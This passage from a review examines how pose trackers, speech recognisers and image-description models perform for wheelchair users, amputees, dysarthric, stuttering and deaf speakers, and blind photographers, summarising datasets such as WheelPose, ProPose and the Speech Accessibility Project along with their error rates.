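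Chandler and colleagues wrote their exclusions down, but a call for "healthy participants" has much the same effect, because no one else is invited. A researcher testing a new sensor may have good reason to recruit people with similar bodies, so that any difference in the results comes from the sensor. Problems arise when other developers reuse the recordings as a general description of how people move.

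Privacy also limits what researchers can collect and release. *Human Locomotion Databases* (2024), a systematic review, lists privacy, safety and experimental constraints as reasons patient data are harder to gather. A person with an unusual limb or walk may be recognisable even with their face blurred. *Sharing Practices for Datasets Related to Accessibility and Aging* (2021), which reviews data from disabled and older people, describes the decision to share such data as a delicate balance of benefits and risks. Some recordings of disabled people may therefore exist but not be open, so a survey of open datasets would miss them.

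Recording people at home would avoid the journey and the rig, but it would worsen the privacy problem and leave the body template unchanged. WheelPose, which Huang and colleagues built to make up for missing data, still models every wheelchair user as having four limbs.

### Missing data and the size of errors

None of these reviews measured how much worse a system works for the people missing from its data. Harvey and colleagues come closest with the 29 studies that compared groups, but they give no combined estimate of the differences. They cite Durkin and Dowling, who found that the mass and balance of body segments vary significantly with age and gender. This shows that the old formulas cannot suit everyone, but it doesn't show how often a clinician would reach a wrong conclusion by using them.

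Errors could be much larger for some disabled people than for others, even if the datasets leave them out equally. A program may find a wheelchair user's elbow as easily as anyone else's, since it looks and bends the same way, but miss the knees behind the wheel. A program that must mark a left wrist will be wrong in every photograph of a person who doesn't have one. Counting the datasets that include disabled people cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers have to run the programs on images of disabled people and check the results for each joint.

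## Experiments on tracking wheelchair users and people with limb loss

In 2024 Huang and colleagues measured how well a standard program tracked wheelchair users in real photographs, trained it further on computer-generated images of them, and measured again. Other researchers have since tested programs on people with residual limbs, prosthetic limbs and running blades, whose bodies do not fit the usual template.

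### WheelPose

To make WheelPose's synthetic images, Huang and colleagues chose 100 motion-capture sequences of real people, excluding any with a lot of travel or leg movement. They described each sequence in words, then used Text2Motion, a program that turns text into movement, to generate another 100 from the descriptions. Finally, they fixed each figure's legs to a wheelchair but let the leg joints move by up to 10 degrees either way so the legs would not look frozen.

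A game engine applied these movements to digital people of varied build, sex and clothing. It placed them against random backgrounds, with random lighting, camera angles and obstructions. Because the engine computes the position of every joint, it can label all 17 COCO keypoints exactly, including an ankle hidden behind a wheel. A desktop computer took about 12 hours to produce 70,000 labelled images.

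Thirteen daily wheelchair users, all with spinal cord injuries, rated how difficult each movement would be for them and how often they made it. The ratings varied a lot between participants, and two with injuries high on the spine found more of the movements difficult. Huang and colleagues then removed the tenth of the Text2Motion movements with the lowest ratings. The program trained on the remaining movements had a keypoint score of 65.53, against 65.19 when they removed a tenth at random. This is weak evidence that the ratings helped, because removing a different random tenth might have changed the score by as much.

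For the test, the team collected 2,464 real images from 84 YouTube videos of wheelchair users talking, dancing, playing basketball and so on. Crowd workers marked the people and their keypoints, and the researchers checked their work. The program was a version of Detectron2, a free toolkit for finding people and objects in images.

The scores are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a program misses people or reports people who are not there. In person detection, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotator's box meets a threshold. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. mAP averages the results over COCO's ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95. Keypoint mAP is calculated the same way, but with COCO's keypoint scores instead of box overlap.

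| Further training | Person detection (mAP) | Keypoints (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.19 | 63.11 |
| Synthetic non-disabled people | 31.03 | 53.26 |
| Synthetic wheelchair users, basic version | 68.68 | 65.18 |
| Synthetic wheelchair users, best version | 69.46 | 67.93 |

Adding synthetic non-disabled people made the program worse at both tasks. The basic version of WheelPose used the same digital bodies and backgrounds, so the improvement it produced must come from the wheelchairs and seated movements. This comparison is the most convincing part of the experiment because it rules out the possibility that adding any synthetic people would have helped.

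The standard program often found the wheelchair user but drew a box that cut off part of their body, so the jump in person detection does not mean that it had missed two wheelchair users in three. It scored 71.49 at the loosest overlap threshold but only 28.50 at an overlap of 0.75. After training on the best version of WheelPose, it scored 90.77 and 82.75 at the same thresholds. The keypoint score rose only slightly overall, but it rose from 6.22 to 35.48 for people who took up less of the picture.

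It is less clear how much of the original difficulty was due to wheelchairs, because rugby and dancing are hard to track whoever is doing them, and Huang and colleagues did not test the program on similar videos of non-disabled people. Looking through the results, the team saw that the standard program did well on wheelchair users who faced the camera, since they look much like anyone else sitting down. It tended to fail when the person turned and the wheelchair hid part of their body, and it sometimes put their legs on the wheels. This suggests that the wheelchair itself caused many of the errors, but the team did not report separate scores for each viewing angle.

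The exact scores may also be a little high, because Huang and colleagues chose the best components for WheelPose by comparing results on the same 2,464 images they used for the final test. Images from the same video resemble one another, so the test set is less varied than the same number of unrelated images would be.

After the extra training, the share of ankles the program placed within a small distance of the annotator's mark rose from about 44% to 78%, but the share of hips fell from about 80% to 65%. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to wheelchairs hiding the hips, but the wheelchairs also hid them before the extra training. A likelier explanation, which the team raises as a general problem, is that the digital figures' hips are not quite where human annotators would mark them. On a looser measure, the trained program still placed 97% of hips correctly.

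Training on WheelPose did not help wheelchair users without legs. The standard program tended to mistake parts of the wheelchair for legs, while the trained one drew legs where a wheelchair user's legs would usually be. The trained program also wrongly detected people in empty wheelchairs. As Treviranus's argument predicts, more data reduced the errors for those wheelchair users who resembled the synthetic figures, all of which had four limbs.

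Huang and colleagues also interviewed two wheelchair users who each had an artificial leg. Both wanted a skeleton that matched their own body and a settings panel where they could mark the site of their amputation. One thought the skeleton should adapt to include the artificial leg, and the other wanted to be able to switch it on and off.

### Newer programs in a laboratory

Pose estimators have improved since the version of Detectron2 that Huang and colleagues used. *SAFER-Activities* (Lamsal, Wickramatilake and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 6,846 images containing 8,324 labelled people in wheelchairs. All ten had been trained on COCO, with no extra training on wheelchair users.

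The weakest program, a small one designed to run quickly, scored 74.0 keypoint mAP. The largest version of ViTPose scored 91.5. It placed 98.6% of hips correctly but only 88.8% of ankles and 89.8% of knees. Ankles and knees were among the hardest points for every program, probably because the wheelchair or the person's own body hid them from some cameras.

The score of 91.5 is not directly comparable with the 63.11 in the WheelPose experiment because the two tests were very different. Lamsal and colleagues took their images from high-resolution cameras around a single room, with little variation in lighting, and they warn that the results may not carry over to ordinary surroundings. They also give no scores for detecting the person, which was the larger problem for Detectron2. Their test does show that a good program trained on COCO can track someone in a wheelchair when the view is clear.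 It also supports the idea that a wheelchair user with four limbs fits the template well enough, and that the remaining errors come mostly from hidden joints.

### AJAHR: removing limbs from a 3D template

Cho and colleagues built AJAHR, a program that fits the 3D body model SMPL to a photograph and can leave out part of an arm or leg to represent an amputee.

To see why their zero matrices remove a limb, consider how SMPL places a wrist. It starts from the elbow and adds the forearm, after turning it in the right direction:

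wrist position = elbow position + *R* × (elbow-to-wrist offset)

Here *R* is a rotation matrix, a grid of nine numbers that changes the direction of the forearm but not its length. If every number in *R* is zero, the second term vanishes and the wrist and everything beyond it land on the elbow, so the forearm and hand shrink to a single point.

This trick needs no change to SMPL, but it can only end a limb at a joint. Someone whose arm ends halfway down the forearm therefore appears either with no forearm or with a whole forearm and no hand. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also left out prostheses.

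The researchers had few photographs of amputees to train on, so they made A3D, a synthetic collection of more than a million images. They fitted the SMPL body model to people in existing photographs, removed a hand, foot or larger part of a limb from the digital body, and added skin and clothing. Then they erased the original person and put the digital amputee into the scene.

AJAHR also has to distinguish missing limbs from hidden ones. Cho and colleagues trained a classifier that labels each limb as intact or amputated at one of three levels, using the photograph and a map of the person's keypoints. If the classifier detects an amputation, AJAHR switches to a store of typical poses learned partly from amputees and zeroes the joints concerned.

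On A3D, the classifier found 92% of amputations, but about a quarter of the amputations it reported were false. On a separate collection of people partly hidden by objects, it was right 95.6% of the time. Even a 4.4% error rate would produce many false alarms in a crowd.

The keypoints may be part of the problem. The classifier was trained on the true keypoints, and Cho and colleagues' labels blank out joints that are missing or hidden. In use, it receives keypoints from ViTPose, which returns a wrist for everyone, so the classifier depends on a program that makes the same assumption it is supposed to correct.

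Cho and colleagues measured the average distance between each estimated joint and its labelled position. They compared AJAHR with TokenHMR, the program they had built it on, after training both on the same data. On 640 test pictures based on web photographs of amputees, the average error was 129 mm for AJAHR and 146 mm for TokenHMR. But for this comparison they gave both programs information about which limbs were missing. When AJAHR used its own classifier to identify the missing limbs, its error rose to 144 mm. On A3D, the same change raised its error from 73 to 88 mm.

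AJAHR loses little accuracy on non-amputees. On 3DPW, a standard collection of outdoor scenes, its average joint error was 72 mm with or without the classifier, against 73 mm for TokenHMR. Its error in estimating the body's surface was slightly higher, at 95 mm against 90 mm. These results suggest that a program can allow for missing limbs and remain accurate for everyone else, but that recognising a missing limb is still the weak point. There is also less evidence on real amputees than the total of 640 pictures suggests, because the team had altered some of them with the software that made A3D.

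### Four ways to label an arm

Three other research groups collected real images of people with limb loss and changed the labels instead of the 3D body. LDPose (2025) contains about 28,000 images and adds eight keypoints for the ends of residual limbs to COCO's 17. It places no keypoints on prostheses. InclusiveVidPose (Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to 313 video clips. ProGait (2025) has 412 clips of four people with above-knee prosthetic legs. Its annotators labelled the parts of each prosthesis as if they were the matching natural joints, such as the knee and ankle.

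Qi and colleagues built on LDPose to make ProPose, which covers natural, residual and prosthetic limbs in one scheme. They added six keypoints, a heel, toe and fingertip on each side, which brings the total to 31. They also gave every keypoint a type:

- **Biological** for a natural joint or the end of a residual limb.
- **Prosthetic** for a point on an artificial limb.
- **Absent** for a point the person does not have, which gets no position.

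The table uses the example of a woman whose left arm ends partway down the forearm. On some days she wears a prosthetic hand with no wrist joint, and on others she wears no prosthesis. Each column shows how an annotator would label her arm under one scheme. The ProGait column is an extrapolation, because that dataset contains only prosthetic legs.

| Part of the left arm | COCO | LDPose | ProGait's rule | ProPose |
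|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow | Marked | Marked | Marked | Biological |
| End of the residual limb | No such keypoint | Marked | No such keypoint | Biological |
| Wrist, with the prosthetic hand | Guessed, somewhere on the device | Not marked | Marked on the device, as a wrist | Absent |
| Wrist, without it | Guessed or left unlabelled | Not marked | No rule | Absent |
| Fingertip, with the prosthetic hand | No such keypoint | No such keypoint | No such keypoint | Prosthetic |
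| Fingertip, without it | No such keypoint | No such keypoint | No such keypoint | Absent |

When a woman wears a prosthetic hand, COCO and ProGait produce nearly the same labels, and a program trained on either would treat her as having an ordinary wrist. LDPose records where her arm ends, which would help someone fit a new prosthesis, but its labels are the same whether or not she is wearing one. ProPose records both the end of her arm and the tip of the device, so software could identify which one touched a cup. If her prosthesis had a wrist joint, the annotator could mark the wrist as Prosthetic.

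ProPose still requires an annotator to judge what a limb is. Two biomechanics experts labelled each image independently and agreed on 94% of them. A third expert settled nearly all the rest. This high agreement does not show whether the people in the photographs would have described their limbs the same way.

### How ProPose trains a program to reject impossible limbs

Better labels may not improve predictions, because prostheses are rare even in a dataset about limb loss. Only 0.19% of elbows in the LDPose images were prosthetic. Qi and colleagues found 1,807 more photographs online and kept 437 of them for testing. They used an image generator to edit the rest into new poses, discarded more than half of the results as faulty, and added 9,558 to the training set. This raised the share of elbows that were prosthetic to 5.81%. All the test images are real photographs.

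They also designed a new loss, called ProLoss. A loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. ProLoss has three parts. One penalises keypoints in the wrong position and ignores those marked Absent, since they have no position. Another penalises the wrong type and gives more weight to rare types, in proportion to 1 ÷ √*N*, where *N* is the number of examples of that type. With 10,000 biological elbows and 100 prosthetic ones, a mistake about a prosthetic elbow would count ten times as much as one about a biological elbow.

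The remaining part deals with combinations that no body could have. If an arm ends below the elbow, it cannot also have a natural wrist. Suppose the program gives a probability *p* that the end of the residual limb is biological, and a probability *q* that the same arm has a biological wrist. With only this one conflict to consider, the program computes

*P* = exp(*p* ÷ 0.2) ÷ [exp(*p* ÷ 0.2) + exp(*q* ÷ 0.2)]

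and receives a penalty of −log *P*. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8, *P* is 0.62 and the penalty is 0.47. If the program lowers *q* to 0.1, *P* rises to 0.98 and the penalty falls to 0.02. Training therefore pushes the program to give up the wrist. In practice the formula adds up every keypoint that conflicts with the residual limb. It discourages impossible limbs but does not forbid them.

Qi and colleagues describe the gain as 2% to 6% for rare prosthetic joints. Its size depends on the program and the comparison. The table gives keypoint mAP and the percentage of keypoints whose type each program identified correctly.

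| Program and training | Keypoint mAP | Biological | Prosthetic | Absent | End of residual limb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTPose-B, real images | 82.0 | 98.2 | 55.1 | 56.6 | 39.1 |
| ViTPose-B, with synthetic images | 81.9 | 97.8 | 63.3 | 58.5 | 40.7 |
| ViTPose-B, with synthetic images and ProLoss | 82.0 | 97.5 | 75.5 | 75.8 | 64.0 |
| RTMPose-M, real images | 88.9 | 98.6 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 47.1 |
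| RTMPose-M, with synthetic images | 88.7 | 98.7 | 79.8 | 76.0 | 67.9 |
| RTMPose-M, with synthetic images and ProLoss | 88.8 | 97.8 | 82.5 | 80.3 | 77.4 |

Most of ViTPose-B's improvement came from ProLoss, while RTMPose-M gained more from the synthetic images. ProLoss also raised a larger ViTPose model's accuracy in recognising prosthetic joints from 89.7% to 91.7%. That model identified 90.2% of the prosthetic joints in frames from ProGait, so it had not merely learned features specific to ProPose's photographs.

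Keypoint mAP hardly changed in any of these comparisons because it still leaves out absent joints. The new training would therefore seem to have achieved nothing if it were judged by mAP alone.

ProLoss slightly reduces accuracy on natural joints. In the larger ViTPose, accuracy on these biological keypoints fell from 99.1% to 98.3%, which nearly doubles the errors. Because these keypoints are so common, overall accuracy also fell, from 97.4% to 97.0%. A developer judging by overall accuracy would reject a change that made the program better for amputees.

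Some of the figures for rare joints are also uncertain. Adding synthetic images raised ViTPose-B's accuracy on prosthetic elbows from 30.2% to 50.4%, but the test set contains only 129 of them. Even if these were independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 50.4% figure would be about 42% to 59%. The gain is probably real, but the model still gets about half of the prosthetic elbows wrong.

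### RSP3D: running blades

A few keypoints cannot describe the curve of a running blade well. In *Prosthesis-Aware 3D Human Pose Estimation*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) recorded six people who use these blades and named the dataset RSP3D, after "running-specific prosthesis". The participants ranged from teenagers to a man in his sixties. Two had above-knee amputations, two had below-knee amputations and two had lost both legs below the knee.

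Two prosthetists helped choose the actions, which included jogging, climbing stairs, squatting and getting up from the floor. Sixteen video cameras and a motion-capture system recorded each person. The team put markers on the body and about every 5 cm along both edges of the blade, to measure the blade's shape as it moved. These measurements make RSP3D a better check on tracking than web photographs, for which nobody has measured the true positions.

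Wen and colleagues tested existing programs without training them on the new recordings. Some fit a body template to the video. These have learned how human joints relate to one another, so they can estimate where a hidden knee should be, but they cannot represent a prosthetic blade. SAM3D Body, the most accurate of them, drew an ordinary lower leg in its place.

SpatialTrackerV2 has no body template. It reconstructs whatever surfaces appear in the video, so it can represent a prosthetic blade. But it has learned nothing about how a thigh joins a hip, and it performs badly when something hides part of the body. It also lost track of thin blades and plain clothing.

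The average error for natural joints was 78 mm for SAM3D Body and 160 mm for the better of two ways of using SpatialTrackerV2. When the team gave SpatialTrackerV2 the true positions of the joints and blade in the flat image, its error fell to 120 mm. Much of the error therefore comes from locating these points in the flat image, and labels such as ProPose's might help with that.

AJAHR was the only program in the test that allowed for amputation, yet its error was 125 mm. It sometimes classified a natural leg as missing when something blocked the view. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AJAHR because the error counts only joints the runner has, so the feet that SAM3D Body invented did not add to its error. Cho and colleagues had also trained AJAHR without prostheses. Even so, this independent test confirms that AJAHR's classifier is unreliable in ordinary movement.

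Wen and colleagues then combined the two approaches. Their hybrid method takes the natural joints from SAM3D Body and deletes any the runner does not have. It takes the blade from SpatialTrackerV2, resizes it so that the two programs' estimates of the body match, and lines up the two estimates at the pelvis. The joint error stays at 78 mm, and the result includes a blade.

The hybrid's estimate of the blade is still far from accurate. Wen and colleagues measured the distance from the surface of each blade, estimated and real, to the nearest point on the other. With the bodies lined up at the pelvis, the hybrid's error was 288 mm. When they moved the estimated blade onto the real one to compare shape alone, the error was 120 mm. SpatialTrackerV2 on its own did slightly better on both measures, but the team had used the runner's true size to scale its output. The hybrid also needed a person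 to supply the site of the amputation and the blade's starting position in the video.

Errors in placing the blade were larger for the two participants with two blades (342 mm) than for the others (257 mm). Wen and colleagues suggest this is because these runners have fewer natural joints to line the blades up with. That is plausible, but age or inexperience may also have contributed, since both were teenagers and one had used blades for less than a year. The results from six people show that the programs fail, but the sample is too small to establish which runners they fail most. The team also says the collection is too small to train a program on reliably.

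### What better tracking would change

Elite runners usually have a coach to watch how they move. Wen and colleagues hope software could give similar feedback to people who run for pleasure or are learning to use a blade. An error of more than 10 cm in the blade's shape is probably too large for that, but software with this error might still be able to count strides or detect that someone has stopped exercising.

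For wheelchair users, Lamsal and colleagues propose cameras that recognise activities and detect falls. Pushing a wheelchair for years can damage the shoulders, and falls are a particular risk during transfers between a wheelchair and a bed or chair. One of their best programs scored 86.7 out of 100 for detecting falls in the wheelchair recordings, on a measure that counts both missed falls and false alarms, but only 63.4 for recognising transfers. For safety, the researchers had actors perform the falls instead of regular wheelchair users, so nobody yet knows how well the program would detect a real fall. A camera at home also reduces the person's privacy, even if it tracks their body more accurately.

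The people in these collections may not be typical of those who would use the software. Videos and photographs from the web probably over-represent athletes and others who choose to appear in public, often in good light and with the limb in full view. An older man with diabetes who has lost a foot and rarely leaves home is less likely to appear. Consent is also harder to obtain for web images. Where Qi and colleagues could not establish the rights to a picture, they replaced the person's face with an invented one.

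For software that the same person uses regularly, the easiest improvement may be to add the settings panel that the two amputees asked Huang and colleagues for. Specifying which limbs were missing reduced AJAHR's error on the web-based pictures from 144 to 129 mm, nearly as large a gain as AJAHR had made over TokenHMR. None of these experiments measured whether anyone ran better, recovered faster or got help sooner after a fall.

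## Recognition tests with disabled speakers and blind photographers

The default in speech recognisers and photo-description apps comes from their training data, which consists mostly of typical voices and of photographs taken by sighted people. These systems have no fixed list of body parts, so nothing in their design rules out a slurred voice or a tilted photograph. More data therefore helps, but transcripts for people with severe speech disabilities are still mostly wrong.

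### Word error rate

Researchers usually grade a speech recogniser by its word error rate. They line up its transcript with a correct one, called the reference, and count the words it substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) and inserted (*I*). If the reference has *N* words, the rate is

(*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*

*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the correct transcript is "how do you spell exercise". One system produced "how do you feel exercise", which gets one word in five wrong, an error rate of 20%. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which substitutes one word and deletes another, an error rate of 40%. The second transcript is still more useful, and it scored 90 out of 100 on a separate measure of preserved meaning, while the first scored 42.

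Such reversals matter more for single sentences than for whole systems. The 29 best systems in Zheng and colleagues' analysis ranked nearly the same on both scores. Many researchers cap the word error rate at 100% for each recording, because it can go higher when a program inserts words nobody said.

### Dysarthric speech

Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles used in speech. Its causes include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a form of motor neurone disease. In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on 732 recordings of eight dysarthric speakers for *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*. Error rates ranged from 1% to 8% for the two speakers with mild dysarthria, from 18% to 32% for the two with moderate dysarthria, and from 52% to 69%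 for the four with severe dysarthria. Good systems stay below 5% on typical speech.

Half of the services were language models that accept audio. They did no better than ordinary recognisers on severe dysarthria, though they might have been expected to guess unclear words from context. GPT-4o sometimes switched to other languages, and telling it to transcribe the English word for word cut its error rate from 60% to 53%. The average error rate across the services was 49% for one of the four speakers with severe dysarthria and 78% for another, so a label such as "severe" is a poor guide to what one person can expect.

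Eight speakers are too few to train a recogniser on. Until 2023 the largest suitable public collection in English held 22 hours of speech from 16 people. The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois set out to collect far more, and Zheng and colleagues used about 415 hours from 524 people for a public competition in 2025. The organisers tested each team's system on speakers it had not been trained on. The baseline, a version of OpenAI's free speech recogniser Whisper with no extra training, had an error rate of 17.82%. Twelve of the 22 teams beat it, and the best reached 8.11% by fine-tuning (further training) a recogniser from NVIDIA.

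This shows that recordings of some dysarthric people can improve recognition of other dysarthric people's speech. But people with Parkinson's disease supplied nearly three quarters of the training speech, because the project recruited only them for most of 2023. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) reports that speech therapists' ratings of intelligibility in the competition data cluster heavily at the mildest of seven levels. Zheng and colleagues had too few test speakers with cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke to report results for them separately.

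*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown, based on tests of 25 newer systems on 11,218 of the project's recordings that clinicians had rated for severity. The table gives results for Qwen3-ASR, which had the lowest overall error rate (13.4%), and a later version of Whisper.

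| Severity rating | Recordings | Qwen3-ASR error rate | Whisper error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal range) | 2,519 | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 7,111 | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 1,436 | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| 4 | 142 | 47.7% | 48.3% |
| 5 | 10 | 73.6% | 80.5% |

The two mildest levels contain 86% of the recordings. Level 5 has ten, which is too few to say how well any system works for people at that level. Even if Qwen3-ASR made no mistakes on those ten, its overall error rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

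Moure and colleagues gave the models a description of each speaker's diagnosis and manner of speaking. This made little difference to some models and made others worse. Voxtral's error rate rose from 13.9% to 18.9% with the correct clinical description and to 19.0% with a description of somebody else.

Fine-tuning Voxtral on other people's recordings worked much better and cut its error rate to 6.7%. The rate roughly halved for people with Parkinson's disease (from 7.5% to 3.7%) and for people with cerebral palsy (from 34.7% to 18.0%), but it was still almost five times as high for people with cerebral palsy. On the 21 recordings Moure and colleagues classed as severe, the fine-tuned model still had an error rate of about 62%.

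### Fine-tuning on one voice

Paulo Condado, a Portuguese researcher with cerebral palsy, has dysarthria. Strangers seldom understand Condado's speech, but family and close friends follow it easily. If people can learn its patterns, a program might too. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how Condado recorded 765 sentences, about three hours and twenty minutes of speech, and used a desktop computer to fine-tune Whisper on them.

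They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original numbers fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. LoRA can build the correction by multiplying a grid of 1,000 by 8 with one of 8 by 1,000, so it learns 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This needs less memory, and having fewer numbers to adjust makes the model less likely to memorise the recordings.

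Lobo, who had not seen the training sentences, wrote 100 new ones for the test. Fine-tuning reduced the error rate on these from 30.4% to 12.4%, or about one word in eight. Condado then built a phone app, AVoz, that sends a recording to the computer and speaks the transcript aloud in a synthetic voice about two seconds after the speaker finishes. Some of the remaining errors disappear when the transcript is read aloud. If the program writes "I scream" for "ice cream", that counts as two wrong words, but the listener hears no mistake.

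Google's Project Euphonia had already shown that fine-tuning on one person's recordings could greatly reduce errors, and in some cases the resulting models recognised short phrases more accurately than human listeners. Euphonia's researchers built these personal models from recordings the speakers supplied. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) reports another personal model, for a German speaker with a brain disease, with an error rate below 10%. Condado's case shows that a disabled person can now both record the speech and build the model at home, though few people have the programming skills to do so.

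The benefit of adding a person's own recordings to other people's is harder to estimate. Condado's error rate fell by 59%, against 48% for the speakers with cerebral palsy in Moure and colleagues' experiment, whose voices the model had not been trained on. But the two tests used different languages, models and sentences. A fairer test would fine-tune a model on many dysarthric speakers, then add recordings of one person and measure the further gain. Long recording sessions may become unnecessary. Moure and colleagues cite a system based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that reached an error rate of about 5% on other recordings from the project after receiving only a few examples of each speaker's voice.

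### Stuttered and deaf speech

Researchers testing speech recognisers on stuttered speech first have to decide what counts as a correct transcript. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) graded 11 recognisers on 3,430 recordings twice, once against a transcript that kept every repetition and once against one that kept only the intended words. NVIDIA's Canary had the lowest error rate on the intended words, at 13.9%, but its rate rose to 22.0% on the full transcript. Another NVIDIA model had the lowest error rate on the full transcript, at 17.2%, but ranked fifth on the intended words, at 27.4%.

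The difference is probably that Canary uses the text it has already produced, which helps it smooth over a repeated sound, while the other model relies more on the sound at each moment and so tends to keep the repetition. Smoothing can also produce serious errors. When someone repeated the start of "therapy" in "I had therapy", Canary produced "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat".

Someone dictating an email may want a model that removes a stutter, while a speech therapist may want one that keeps it. The Speech Accessibility Project's competition scored each recording against both kinds of transcript and used the lower error rate. This avoids penalising either choice, but a buyer could not tell from the score which one a system makes.

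Results for deaf speakers vary even more. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) tested Amazon's Alexa with deaf and hard-of-hearing people using their natural voices. Alexa made no mistakes with half of the participants. It recognized nothing that two others said, and they often could not wake it. Error rates for the rest ranged from 0.6% to 31%. An average error rate would describe hardly any of these participants, so someone choosing a device would learn more from trying it for five minutes.

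### Photographs taken by blind people

Blind people use photo-description apps to identify food, medicine and other things around the home. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four vision-language models, which take in both images and text, on 1,859 photographs that blind and low-vision people had taken of products. The best model, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of products in clear photographs but only 75% in photographs with problems such as blur, poor framing or rotation. Its accuracy fell to 69% when a photograph had more than one problem. Rounded cans and panels of nutritional information were especially difficult.

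Blind people took the clear photographs too, so the gap comes from the quality of the pictures, not from who took them. Sighted people could still recognise the products in several photographs where all four models failed, so those photographs contained enough information to identify the products. Newer models may do better, but a developer who tests them only on clear photographs would not find out.

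Identifying a product is also easier than answering questions about it. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. Its initial descriptions scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but it answered 22.2% of follow-up questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. Of its answers about text and graphics, 34.6% contained at least one invented detail.

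Extra training can help with some of this material. *Learning to Read Braille* (2026) tested models on 259 real photographs of Braille and found that they often gave a plausible but wrong reading. The researchers also trained compact models on computer-generated Braille, and these read the real photographs better than any general vision-language model working without other software. Synthetic data may transfer well here because Braille follows fixed rules, so a computer can reproduce it more faithfully than the way a person sits in a wheelchair.

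### White canes and other assistive devices

These newer tests did not measure how well models recognise white canes. The main evidence on such devices is older and concerns CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP. On average, they were 15 percentage points less accurate on images from blind and low-vision people than on images from the web. The gap was 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst.

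To find out whether the objects themselves were part of the problem, the researchers used videos that 67 blind and low-vision people had made of their own belongings. They picked out 55 "disability objects", such as white canes, Braille displays and sensors that beep when a cup is nearly full. For each test they gave CLIP a frame from a video and 20 possible names, and CLIP chose the name that matched best. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

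In a second version of the test, the researchers gave CLIP five example images of each object instead of the object's name. They averaged the lists of numbers CLIP produced for the five images, then gave each new image the label of the object whose average was closest to the new image's own list. The table shows the accuracy of both methods, averaged over all 25 versions of CLIP.

| Objects and setting | Names only | Five examples |
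|---|---|---|
| Disability objects, filmed alone | 41.8% | 86.2% |
| Other objects, filmed alone | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Disability objects, among clutter | 25.8% | 54.5% |
| Other objects, among clutter | 50.9% | 69.1% |

Five examples nearly closed the gap for objects filmed alone. CLIP could evidently distinguish a white cane from other objects by sight, so much of the problem was matching the object to its name. For objects filmed among clutter, a gap of nearly 15 points remained, and even 40 examples did not remove it. A person looking for a cane in a hallway is more likely to take a cluttered picture.

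The captions CLIP learns from help explain its trouble with names. Massiceti and colleagues searched three large collections of captioned images for 222 terms for disability objects and 312 terms for non-disability objects. In one collection, they found 18,326 mentions of disability objects and 425,046 of non-disability objects. Per term, the non-disability objects appeared about 16 times as often, and the ratio was similar in all three collections. That similarity also explains why larger collections raised accuracy overall but left the gap much the same. One collection had seven times as many descriptive phrases as another but fewer than four times as many distinct ones.

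Users' wording can also cause errors. Blind people often describe things by touch, but CLIP was about 7 points more accurate when the researchers described an object by colour ("yellow mug") than by material ("plastic cup"). Colours appeared about four times as often as materials in the captions. Image generators that contain CLIP can have the same problems.

### Errors that users cannot check

Wrong descriptions matter most to people who cannot check them by looking. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which blind participants noticed only half of a program's mistakes in recognising food, even after repeated attempts. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study, the app gave a wrong address, wrong cooking times and a medicine dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. The participants, all experienced users of such apps, still rated it 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness.

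Blind and low-vision people can often get a second opinion from a sighted friend or a volunteer on a video call, but they do not always want one. More than half of the 86 surveyed by Garg and colleagues would use only AI when privacy mattered most. That is reasonable for a personal letter or a pregnancy test, but it removes the person most likely to notice a mistake. Users who get a refusal at least know they need help, so an app that declines to read a label it cannot make out may be safer than one that scores higher by guessing.

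AVoz speaks its transcript aloud, so Condado can hear a mistake and say the sentence again. A deaf person reading captions, however, cannot check them against the sound. The same error rate can therefore be tolerable in one assistive product and dangerous in another.

### The work of being understood

The word error rate does not measure the effort of repeating a sentence. Suppose a five-word command works only if the program gets every word right, and each word has the same independent chance of being wrong. At an error rate of 5%, the command would work 77% of the time, and a speaker would need 1.3 attempts on average. At Condado's 12.4%, it would take 1.9 attempts. At 52%, the best result for severe dysarthria in Alsayegh and Masood's test, it would take 39. Real errors cluster in difficult sentences, so more commands would work the first time than this calculation suggests, but repeating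 a failed command would help less.

Alsayegh and Masood also left out recordings of fewer than three words, such as "stop", although people who control their homes by voice depend on short commands. Tests on finished recordings cannot show whether a voice assistant would have interrupted the speaker. An incorrect word also counts the same whether the speaker can ignore it or has to correct it by hand, which is slow for someone whose disability also affects their hands.

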